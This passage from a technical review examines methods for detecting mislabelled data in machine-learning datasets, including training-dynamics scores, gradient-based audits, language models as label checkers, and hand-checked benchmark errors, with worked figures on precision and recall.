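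Jia and colleagues tested the new detector on two real datasets by removing the images it flagged and retraining. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.4% on 50 classes of WebVision and from 64.2% to 68.2% on 100,000 images from Clothing1M. Removing the images flagged by AUM raised accuracy less, to 80.2% and 66.5%. Without human checks of the flagged images, the new detector's precision on these datasets is unknown.

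### Why the share of wrong labels matters

Planted errors are often far more common than errors in carefully labelled datasets, and this alone can make a detector look precise. If ρ is the share of labels that are wrong, R is recall and F is the share of right labels that the detector flags, then

precision = ρR / (ρR + (1 − ρ)F).

The detector in the earlier AUC example flagged 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, its precision would depend on the number of errors as follows.

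| Wrong labels | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 40,000 (40%) | 36,000 | 3,000 | 92% |

To reach 90% precision when 1% of labels are wrong, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the correct labels. A precision of 92% in an experiment with 40% planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector would perform on a dataset with few errors.

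Recall and the false-alarm rate would in fact change with the share of wrong labels. Seedat and colleagues found that all the methods got worse as the share of hard examples approached a half, and they recommend using the methods only when that share is low. With more wrong labels in the training data, the model learns less reliably which labels are right. Rare errors are therefore easier to distinguish from right labels, but right labels outnumber them so heavily that even a small false-alarm rate can flag more right labels than wrong ones.

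False alarms are also concentrated in certain examples, such as rare ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wrong labels and 5,000 rare but correctly labelled examples, and the detector flags 90% of each group. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other 94,000 labels, its precision is only 900 out of 5,400, or 17%.

### The label-swap audit

The best recent case for automatic detection comes from Li and colleagues, whose label-swap audit needs only a trained model and its labelled training data. It works even after the model has memorised the wrong labels, when confidence and loss computed from the final model are much less useful. The audit has five steps:

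1. For each example, compute the gradient for its assigned label. The gradient has one number for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change that the example calls for. The audit uses only some of the parameters in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Drop the signs and divide each number by their total, so that the results add up to 1. They now describe where in the network the example calls for changes, but not how large the changes are.
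3. Average these patterns for each class, and find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Give the example that class as a temporary label and compute its pattern again.
5. Flag the example if its pattern fits the temporary label better than the assigned one. The fit is the similarity to the label's own class average minus the highest similarity to any other class average.

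For example, a cat labelled "dog" might have a fit of −0.05 with "dog" and 0.10 with "cat", so the audit would flag it and propose "cat". The audit needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same example.

The division in the second step allows the audit to work after memorisation. Li and colleagues show that the gradient for a label with probability p contains the factor 1 − p. When memorisation raises p from 0.1 to 0.999, this factor falls from 0.9 to 0.001, and the whole gradient shrinks with it. Dividing by the total cancels the factor. The result still combines the features of a cat with the changes needed to predict "dog", a combination that differs from the usual pattern of either class.

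The audit's scores reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N, about 40% of which are wrong. The loss and two measures of the gradient's size reached 0.73 to 0.76. The two image models tested had already memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels. Auditing 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds.

A record of training would have been just as useful. On the same labels, the loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.98. The audit is therefore most valuable to someone who receives a finished model without its training history.

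On CIFAR-100N and the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the audit flagged 31% to 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of 94% to 98%. About 40% of the labels in these datasets are wrong, which makes high precision easier to reach. With the original CIFAR-100 labels, the audit flagged 1.0% of the examples. If it flagged 1% of the correct labels in a dataset where 1% of labels are wrong, and found 45% of the wrong ones, its precision would be about 31%. This estimate may be too low, because some of the original labels it flagged could be wrong.

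### Estimating the number of errors

Li and colleagues also use the share of flagged examples as an estimate of the error rate, which they call the reading. The number of wrong labels flagged equals the number of flags times precision, and it also equals the number of wrong labels times recall. Setting the two equal gives

reading = true error rate × recall / precision.

In one model's audit of the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the true error rate was 39.4%, recall was 0.72 and precision was 0.97. The formula (error rate × recall / precision) gives 29%, which matches the audit's estimate. The estimate is too low because the wrong labels the audit missed outnumber the correct labels it flagged. An accurate estimate doesn't require accurate flags, since a detector with a recall and a precision of 0.5 would give the exact error rate even though half its flags were mistaken.

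The paper describes the reading as a lower bound on the share of wrong labels once a model has fitted its training labels. That holds when recall is lower than precision, but measuring either requires checking some labels. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, one model's reading after two epochs was 36.1%, although only 19.2% of the labels were wrong. The audit had also flagged many correct labels that the model had not yet learned. After 40 epochs, the reading was 13.1%.

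The audit was much less reliable on text. Its mean AUC across nine combinations of model and dataset was 0.72, still well above other scores from the final model, which had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58. On news articles where 37.4% of the human labels were wrong, the audit's readings ranged from 0.6% to 1.0% across five runs of one language model. On pairs of questions with 38.8% planted errors, its readings for the same kind of model ranged from 2.3% to 46.7% across five runs. Two of those five readings were above the true rate, so they were not valid lower bounds.

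### Errors that the audit misses

Many of the missed errors involve labels that people also easily confuse, such as the closely related classes in CIFAR-100N. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10H, where they labelled each image with the choice of one random annotator. About 5% of these labels were wrong. Among images where at least 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, the audit found 39% of the wrong labels, but among images with less agreement it found only 11% to 18%.

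The less clear images had 62% of the wrong labels and only 10% of the right ones. Out of every 100 errors, the audit would find about 7 to 11 of the 62 on less clear images and 15 of the other 38. Removing the flagged labels would leave fewer errors, but the share on less clear images, where errors need careful human judgement, would rise from 62% to about 70%.

### What a gain from retraining can show

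Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained each model. Accuracy rose in all 22 image experiments, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by only −1.7 to +1.8 points, so the gain came from the audit's choice of examples.

Experiments with very high error rates raise the average a lot. With 60% planted errors, accuracy rose by 28 to 47 points. On CIFAR-10H, with about 5% wrong labels, it rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

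A gain in accuracy after retraining does not show that every removed label was wrong, because removing wrong labels can help more than losing right ones hurts. On Food-101N, for example, one model's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.2% although 27% of the removed labels were right. Average accuracy can also hide losses on rare kinds of image. If 10 of 10,000 test images show trucks from above, a model that goes from recognising all of them to none loses only 0.1 percentage points.

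Retraining also can't reliably show which of two detectors is more precise. Li and colleagues compared the audit with confident learning, which looks for errors using predictions from models that did not train on the labels in question. Across 11 experiments, removing the examples each method flagged gave almost the same average accuracy, 90.2% for the audit and 90.3% for confident learning. However, 6% of the labels the audit removed were correct, compared with 15% for confident learning.

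Retraining on corrected labels is a somewhat stricter test than retraining with the flagged examples removed, since a mistaken correction adds a new error while a mistaken removal only loses an example. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report that a network for medical images made 33.8% fewer test errors after further training on labels that their detector had changed. This is strong evidence that the changes helped overall, but it doesn't establish that any particular correction was right.

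### What a null result can show

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) studied 870,514 apps and found no benefit from removing suspect labels. The data label an app "removed" if it disappeared between two observations and "stable" if it did not. The model is meant to predict which apps break the store's rules, so the label is wrong for an app that its developer withdrew voluntarily or a spam app that Google has not yet caught.

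They used three detectors, none of them based on training dynamics. One flags apps that are unusual for their label, one flags apps whose nearest neighbours mostly have the other label, and one flags apps whose label differs from a simple classifier's prediction. They then trained a new model on the 609,359 training apps with the flagged ones left out. The AUC in the table is the chance that the new model ranks a random "removed" app as more likely to disappear than a random "stable" one. With no apps left out, the AUC was 0.791.

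| Reason for leaving apps out | Apps left out | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors flagged them | 5,288 | −0.0009 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | −0.0026 |
| Neighbours have the other label | 162,690 | −0.0056 |
| Classifier predicts the other label | 185,451 | −0.0227 |
| At least one detector flagged them | 275,254 | −0.0218 |

This doesn't show that the flagged labels were right. The apps that all three detectors flagged make up less than 1% of the data, too few to affect the result much even if every label was wrong. The larger groups probably include many correctly labelled apps that help the model with difficult cases, so removing them could do more harm than good.

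The test labels come from the same two observations, so they contain the same kinds of error. These errors can hide an improvement or even make it look like a loss, as the food dataset shows. Suppose the botany project corrects all its tomato labels to "fruit" but tests its model on new photographs with the shop's labels, which mark 90% of tomatoes as "vegetable". The original model predicted "vegetable" for tomatoes and matched 90% of their labels, while the model trained on corrected labels predicts "fruit" and matches 10%. If tomatoes are 5% of the photographs, correcting the training labels lowers measured accuracy by four percentage points.

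A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged reached an AUC of 0.25. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank apps the wrong way round, and Dobles Montalvan and colleagues argue from this result that the flagged labels are inconsistent with the rest of the data. But two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict the usual patterns, so a model trained on those apps would probably learn the patterns in reverse even if the labels were right.

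Their comparison with malware scanners is better evidence because it does not depend on the detectors. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected among "removed" apps that at least five antivirus engines and a separate analysis tool had identified as risky. This is consistent with developers having withdrawn many of the flagged apps voluntarily. The comparison can't show why a particular app was removed, since an app may break the store's spam rules without containing anything a malware scanner would detect.

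## Telling label errors from valid disagreement

Swayamdipta and colleagues counted label errors and ambiguous examples together in their manual check of SNLI. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues separated the two in *VARIERR NLI* (2024). They built a dataset, VariErr, from 500 inference items in ChaosNLI and had people judge every label in it.

### Annotators judging their own reasons

The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They gave each item one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence. This produced 878 different labels and 1,933 explanations across the 500 items. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

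A label counts as an error if no annotator upheld their own explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) are errors. The other 749 are valid, an average of 1.5 per item.

In one item, the text says that, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, "they" made little effort to convert local people or expand into the interior. The statement is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local residents and allowed expansion. All four annotators chose "contradiction". Three later upheld their own explanations, and the fourth answered "I don't know". One upheld explanation is enough to make a label valid, so "contradiction" is valid. One annotator had also chosen "entailment", but the explanation was about a speaker who does not understand and seems to belong to another item. Everyone rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it, so "entailment" is an error.

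In another item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. All three labels had supporters at first.

| Label | Explanation, shortened | Author's later judgment | Approvals from the other annotators | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | rejected | 0 of 3 | error |
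| Neutral | The text gives no maximum price (two annotators) | upheld by both | 6 of 6 | valid |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | rejected | 2 of 3 | error |

"Contradiction" counts as an error here only because the annotator who chose it later changed their mind. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a rule based on their judgments would have made the label valid. Across the dataset, however, requiring each label to have an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted would raise the number of errors from 129 to 236. A detector's measured precision therefore depends on which rule the researchers choose.

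Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to see what each rule can catch. They treat a label as the truth plus three kinds of error:

error = β (difficulty of the item) + ρ (the annotator's stable tendencies) + σ (slips that vary from one occasion to the next).

An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but marks the claim false when tired, makes a slip. An annotator without medical knowledge may mark a true claim about vitamin D and fractures false every time. Others may misunderstand the task. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error in VariErr. Asking people to judge their own explanations again should catch many slips, but someone who has misunderstood the task will probably stand by the same mistake a month later. Other annotators can catch that mistake unless they share the misunderstanding.

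The procedure also takes a lot of annotators' time. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or 164 hours in total for 500 items. At that rate, 100,000 items would take about 33,000 hours.

### How well the scores found the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several methods by having each rank the 878 labels from most to least suspect. To get training-dynamics scores, they trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on the labels from the first round. They then made two rankings, one starting with the lowest mean confidence and the other with the highest variability.

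Another method tested on VariErr was Metadata Archaeology, which Siddiqui and colleagues published in 2023. It compares each label's training record with the records of labels that people have already checked, instead of averaging the record. Each record is a list of the label's losses, −log p, one for each epoch. The method finds the 20 checked labels with the most similar lists and uses the share of errors among them as the score, so 6 errors would give a score of 0.30. In this test, half of VariErr supplied the checked labels for the other half.

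The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the item, its labels and the annotators' explanations, and asked for the probability that each explanation made sense. The human rankings used either how many people had chosen a label or how many times other annotators had approved its explanations.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
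| Random order | 0.147 | 14.7 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.176 | 21 | 0.376 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 0.177 | 18.3 | 0.442 |
| Variability | 0.223 | 22.7 | 0.500 |
| Mean confidence | 0.228 | 23.7 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4 | 0.313 | 46 | 0.474 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 0.325 | 35 | 0.498 |
| Number of the four annotators choosing the label | 0.408 | 42 | 0.408 |
| Other annotators' approvals | 0.465 | 47 | 0.478 |

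Mean confidence was only about 1.5 times as good as a random ranking, and did even worse than on the real errors in CoNLL-2003. Metadata Archaeology did little better than chance, even with hundreds of checked labels to learn from. A better formula for summarising the training record is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, at least for this model and dataset.

Valid disagreement accounts for many of the false alarms, but not all. About 18 to 30 of the top 100 labels from each training-dynamics method were the only valid label for their item. The language models and the human rankings each had at most 11 such labels in their top 100, so nearly all their false alarms came from items with several valid labels.

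The training-dynamics scores hardly correlated with the human judgments, and some of the correlations were negative. By comparison, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the crowdworkers' votes. A low training-dynamics score evidently reflects something other than what makes people doubt a label.

Even the best human ranking had only 47 errors in its top 100, out of a possible 100. Some of the gap comes from the rule itself, which treats each author's second opinion as decisive whatever the others think.

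### Combining the scores with human labels

The weak correlation is an advantage, because a score that repeated the annotators' opinions would add no information. Between one and four annotators chose each label, so ranking labels by that number produces many ties. Each of the three errors in the Jesuit and newspaper items was chosen by only one annotator, but so were some valid labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used each of the other methods to break these ties.

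With mean confidence as the tie-breaker, average precision rose from 0.408 to 0.504, the best result in the study. Using the other annotators' approvals, which required a second round of work, achieved 0.465. The combined ranking needs only the first-round labels and one training run, so it would suit existing datasets that have kept every annotator's label.

Mean confidence has only a small lead over some alternatives. Breaking the ties with the votes of 100 crowdworkers gave 0.498, and the result for mean confidence had a standard deviation of 0.007 across three training runs. There is no figure for breaking the ties at random. But breaking them with GPT-3.5 made the ranking worse, so not every tie-breaker would give the gain that mean confidence did.

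The comparison may underestimate training dynamics. The model was small and trained on only 500 items, all from a collection selected for low agreement. Its training data left out how many annotators chose each label. Unlike GPT-4, it also had no access to the explanations, which may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its score of 0.313 is best read as a historical result rather than a limit on what language models can do.

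### Language models as label checkers

A language model can judge a label directly from the item and the task's instructions, without training on the dataset. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They averaged the probabilities from two older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each given four versions of the instructions. They counted a label as disputed if the average probability was higher for the other answer.

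Two of the authors then labelled 222 examples, including all the disputed ones. They worked independently, in random order, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. The results below are for 160 examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Text judged | Disputed labels | Errors among them | Errors as a share of all 160 labels |
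|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 (43%) | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 55 | 34 (62%) | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 28 | 13 (46%) | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 (28%) | 6.2% |

In BEGIN, for example, a source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the two authors also judged the reply consistent.

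Of the 182 disputed labels, 84 (46%) were errors. The share rose to more than two thirds when the models gave the other answer a probability above 95%. A person who reviews only these cases will spend less time on correct labels, though nearly a third of the flags may still be false alarms.

In 69.3% of the changes the reviewers made during discussion, one of them had noticed an inconsistency that the other had missed. The reviewers also settled on one answer per example, so the study can't show how many disputed labels were defensible minority views.

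Untrained crowdworkers did far worse. Nahum and colleagues had to reject almost half of their submissions, and agreement among the rest was close to chance. Outperforming these crowdworkers is a low standard for a model meant to replace expert review.

Models can also find valid labels that annotators have left out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of sentences in several languages, a sentence can have more than one label for what it reveals about its speaker. An expert relabelled the examples on which a model and the original annotators disagreed. For eight of the nine label types, more than 90% of the labels that annotators had assigned to these examples were right. But the annotators had often found only about half of the labels that applied. For instance, they had missed "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" A score computed only for assigned labels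 can't find such omissions.

### Models that write and judge explanations

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators in both rounds of VariErr with language models. They used two models with about 70 billion parameters and two with 7 or 8 billion, from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored each of its own explanations for validity from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

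Three of the four models wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, whereas people explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. Valid labels therefore had to be separated from invalid ones mainly in the second round, when the models scored the explanations. Three of the models gave their explanations average scores of 0.80 to 0.85 when they were shown them one at a time, and lower scores when they were shown the competing explanations together.

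The larger Llama model reached an average precision of 0.268 on VariErr's errors when it read explanations from all four models. This was the best of 12 settings and the only one to beat mean confidence (0.228). The smaller models scored between 0.136 and 0.164, close to the 0.147 of a random ranking. GPT-4 had reached 0.313 with human-written explanations, but it is also a different model, so the gap doesn't establish that human explanations are better.

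Having a model check its own explanations may be part of the problem. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports better results when a different model does the checking, and suggests that models favour their own output. In EVADE, each model could read the others' explanations but still scored its own.

Zuo and colleagues also removed flagged labels from VariErr and trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict the distribution of votes in ChaosNLI.

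| Labels removed from VariErr | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.584 | 0.625 |
| Those rejected by their human authors | 0.550 | 0.613 |
| Those flagged by language models, range over 12 settings | 0.586–0.642 | 0.629–0.676 |

They conclude that removing the errors found by models improves training more than removing those found by people. That is true of these F1 scores, but it doesn't show that the models found more real errors. The best result for BERT came from using the smaller Qwen model in a setting where its average precision was 0.145, no better than chance at finding the errors that annotators had admitted. The models trained after the removals usually predicted distributions no closer to the crowdworkers' votes than models trained with nothing removed. But those votes include mistakes, so a model can score worse on this test by learning to avoid invalid labels.

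### Errors that the judge and the label share

Checking only disputed labels misses every error that the models and the original annotators share. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label for the 458 examples that their models did not dispute. If 5% of those labels were wrong, there would be 23 more errors, and the models would have found 84 of 107 errors, a recall of 79%. If 15% were wrong, there would be 69 more errors, and recall would be 55%. The true rate is unknown because no one checked a sample of the undisputed labels.

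Correcting only disputed labels can also raise the combined models' measured accuracy but never lower it, because the reviewers don't change any label the models agree with. Much of the reported improvement may be real, since the reviewers did find wrong labels, but its size is uncertain until someone checks the undisputed labels too.

Models and annotators may share an error because they read an unclear instruction the same way. A model may also have seen the dataset during its training. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the labels would be more likely to repeat the errors than to detect them.

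Adding more judges helps less than one might expect if they tend to make the same mistakes, as *JABER* (2026) explains. In a simple model where the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging n judges is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five judges with r = 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

Recent work suggests that such correlations are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of these other judges. Shared training, a literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters could each have contributed.

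*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity test questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer, which differed from the official one. GPT-5.4 then checked the flagged questions against authoritative sources and found that only 23.8% of the official answers were wrong. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Models that agree with each other against a label can therefore still be wrong most of the time, perhaps because they lack the same specialist knowledge.

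A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another may still be biased. In *METC* (2026), professional annotators judged labels that programs had given to grammar corrections. Two language models agreed with the professionals 62% to 71% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other about 65% of the time. But on English text the two models agreed with each other 74.5% of the time, and both rated one program slightly above another, while the professionals slightly favoured the other. The difference between the programs was too small to show that the models were wrong, but the models' closer agreement with each other could come from a shared bias.

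The best way to expose errors that people and models share is to use a completely different kind of check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used a program to test mathematical statements, which had been translated into a formal language, on actual numbers. In one dataset, the program flagged 41 statements that were labelled "correct", and experts found real defects in all 41. A language model's check had missed many of the defects that the program found. Most labelling tasks have no such test, so someone has to review a random sample of the labels on which people and models agree.

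### When a model may stand in for an annotator

Comparing a model with the majority label doesn't show whether it is as good as a human annotator, since people also disagree with the majority. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a statistical test that compares groups of annotators with and without the model. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With the recommended settings, the test works as follows:

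1. Draw a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Compute alpha for these labels, which gives R_h.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and compute alpha again, which gives R_m.
4. Compute R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h). The last term allows for a small loss of agreement.
5. Repeat the draw many times. The model passes if the result is positive in more than 95% of the draws.

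On ChaosNLI, R_h was 0.28, so the allowance was 0.072 and the group with the model could have an alpha as low as about 0.21. In practice the alpha has to be higher, because the result varies between draws. An earlier method, the Alternative Annotator Test of 2025, required the same people to label every item, and 11 of the 20 datasets in the new study did not meet that condition.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on those datasets, which contained text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best instructions for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one form of instructions. Results varied greatly by task, so a good result on one task is a poor reason to trust the same model on another. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. About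 100 items with several human labels each were often enough to run the test.

The test can be checked against known answers on CIFAR-10H, where human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports the test for photographs with one right answer, though the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. It is also not very informative when people hardly agree, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

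Passing is weaker evidence that a model can tell errors from valid disagreement. Two random annotators would give the same label to the item about the men at the bar 51% of the time (0.56² + 0.44² ≈ 0.51). A model that always answered "contradiction" would match a random annotator 56% of the time. Adding this model to the group would therefore raise agreement, even though it would treat the valid label "neutral" as wrong.

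Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't recover the missing variation. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models each label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of the human labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of human labels reached 0.47. Having only three to five annotators per comment lowers all these correlations, but it can't explain why the smaller model's was about twice as high.

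Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators when their backgrounds may affect their answers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

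## Checking benchmark labels by hand

A wrong label in a test set can make a correct prediction count as a mistake, or a prediction that repeats the error count as correct. Larson and Leach found something wrong with 10.8% of the test labels in RVL-CDIP, yet the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. A model with that score must match almost nine in ten of the faulty labels.

### Why test sets are a special case

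Developers don't normally train models on test examples, so those examples have no training dynamics unless a developer trains a model on the test set. The usual alternative is cross-validation. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and predicts the labels of the fifth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Such a model can't have memorised the example's wrong label, but it may still predict the wrong label for a rare example that is labelled correctly.

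Deleting every test item whose label a model disagrees with also removes correctly labelled items that the model got wrong. This favours that model and others that make similar mistakes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 correctly labelled items, and models A, B and C each get 100 of them wrong, so all three have 90% accuracy. B shares 90 of its mistakes with A, and C shares 50. After someone deletes the 100 items that A gets wrong, A's accuracy rises to 100%, B's to 98.9% and C's to 94.4%, and the new ranking reflects only how many mistakes each model shares with A.

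Requiring many models to agree makes the choice less dependent on any one model, but it still removes correctly labelled examples. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 66 classifiers all got the same 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images wrong. Human reviewers had reached a verdict on 1,833 of these, finding 61% mislabelled. Deleting the whole group would remove about 700 images with correct labels. Most of those show several objects, but about 200 show a single object that no model recognised, and a hard test needs images like these.

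Other developers do the opposite and build hard benchmarks from the items that models fail, which collects label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Human selection can remove many of these errors. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from the images that a classifier got wrong. An annotator who labelled a sample of the selected images blind put the error rate at 10%, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* applied only the classifier step to ImageNet, and 24% of the labels on the images it kept were wrong.

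### Confident learning

A safer use of a model is to choose which labels people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Their detector, confident learning, estimates how many examples of each class carry the label of another:

1. For each example, obtain the probability of every class from a model that did not train on that example.
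2. For each class, average the model's probability for that class over the examples with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for the class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, count it only for the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Scale the counts for each label so that they add up to the number of examples with that label. The counts in which the label and the estimated class differ give the estimated number of errors.
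5. Rank the examples by the probability of the assigned label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the lowest-ranked ones, up to the number estimated in step 4.

Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "dog", and the probability thresholds are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat". A photograph with a probability of 0.75 for "cat" reaches neither threshold. If 72 photographs count as dogs, 8 count as cats and 20 reach neither threshold, the method uses only the 80 that were counted. Since 8 of those 80 count as cats, it estimates that 10 of the 100 labels are wrong.

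Separate thresholds account for classes that the model generally predicts with low confidence. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. The last step ranks examples by a margin, as AUM does, but computes it from one set of predictions instead of averaging it over training.

### What crowdworkers found in ten datasets

For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues used a ready-made ResNet-50 classifier. For most of the other datasets, they trained a model on the training set and cross-validated it on the test set. QuickDraw, Caltech-256 and Amazon Reviews have no separate test set, so they searched all of each dataset.

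Five crowdworkers judged each item. They saw it next to typical examples of its assigned class and of the class the detector suggested, with the two classes in random order. They could choose either class, both or neither. The item counted as an error unless at least three of the five chose only the assigned class.

| Dataset | Size | Flagged | Checked | Counted as errors | Share of checked items | Share of dataset |
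|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256, photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw, doodles | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
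| 20news, forum posts | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDb, film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet, sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items, and the confirmed errors made up 3.3% of each dataset. Precision ranged from 15% to 90%, so deleting every flagged item would remove mostly correctly labelled examples from MNIST and mostly mislabelled ones from AudioSet. The false alarms included two unusual but correctly labelled pictures, one of a partly visible sewing machine and one of a runway seen from inside an aeroplane, labelled "airplane".

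The "errors" counted here are of several kinds. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, most workers chose the suggested label for 1,428 and "neither" for 293. In another 597, most workers saw both classes, so the assigned label was valid but incomplete. The remaining 598 had no majority. Counting only the first two groups gives 1,721 wrong labels, or 3.4% of the dataset instead of 5.8%. Among the IMDb reviews, 552 of the 725 "errors" had no majority for either label.

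### Errors among the unflagged images

The average of 3.3% is a lower bound on problems of this kind, because the workers checked only flagged items. To see what the detector had missed, the three authors and an experienced annotator reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class, without knowing which images were flagged.

| Verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
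|---|---|---|
| Only the assigned label fits | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| Only the suggested label fits | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither label fits | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Both labels fit | 13.1% | 9.1% |

The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the dataset. The detector flagged 11% of the images, so the overall rate is 0.11 × 41% + 0.89 × 16%, or about 19%. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the label error rate in ImageNet's validation set is closer to 20% than to 6%.

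Leaving out the images that both labels fit gives an error rate of about 9%. Roughly 3 percentage points come from flagged images and 6 from unflagged ones, so the detector found about a third of the plainly wrong labels. These figures are rough because one image per class is not a random sample of either group.

### Changes in model rankings

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models on ImageNet. Removing the errors from the whole test set barely changed the ranking, but on the 1,428 images with a clear correction, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They gradually removed correctly labelled images and estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors rose from 2.9% to 9%.

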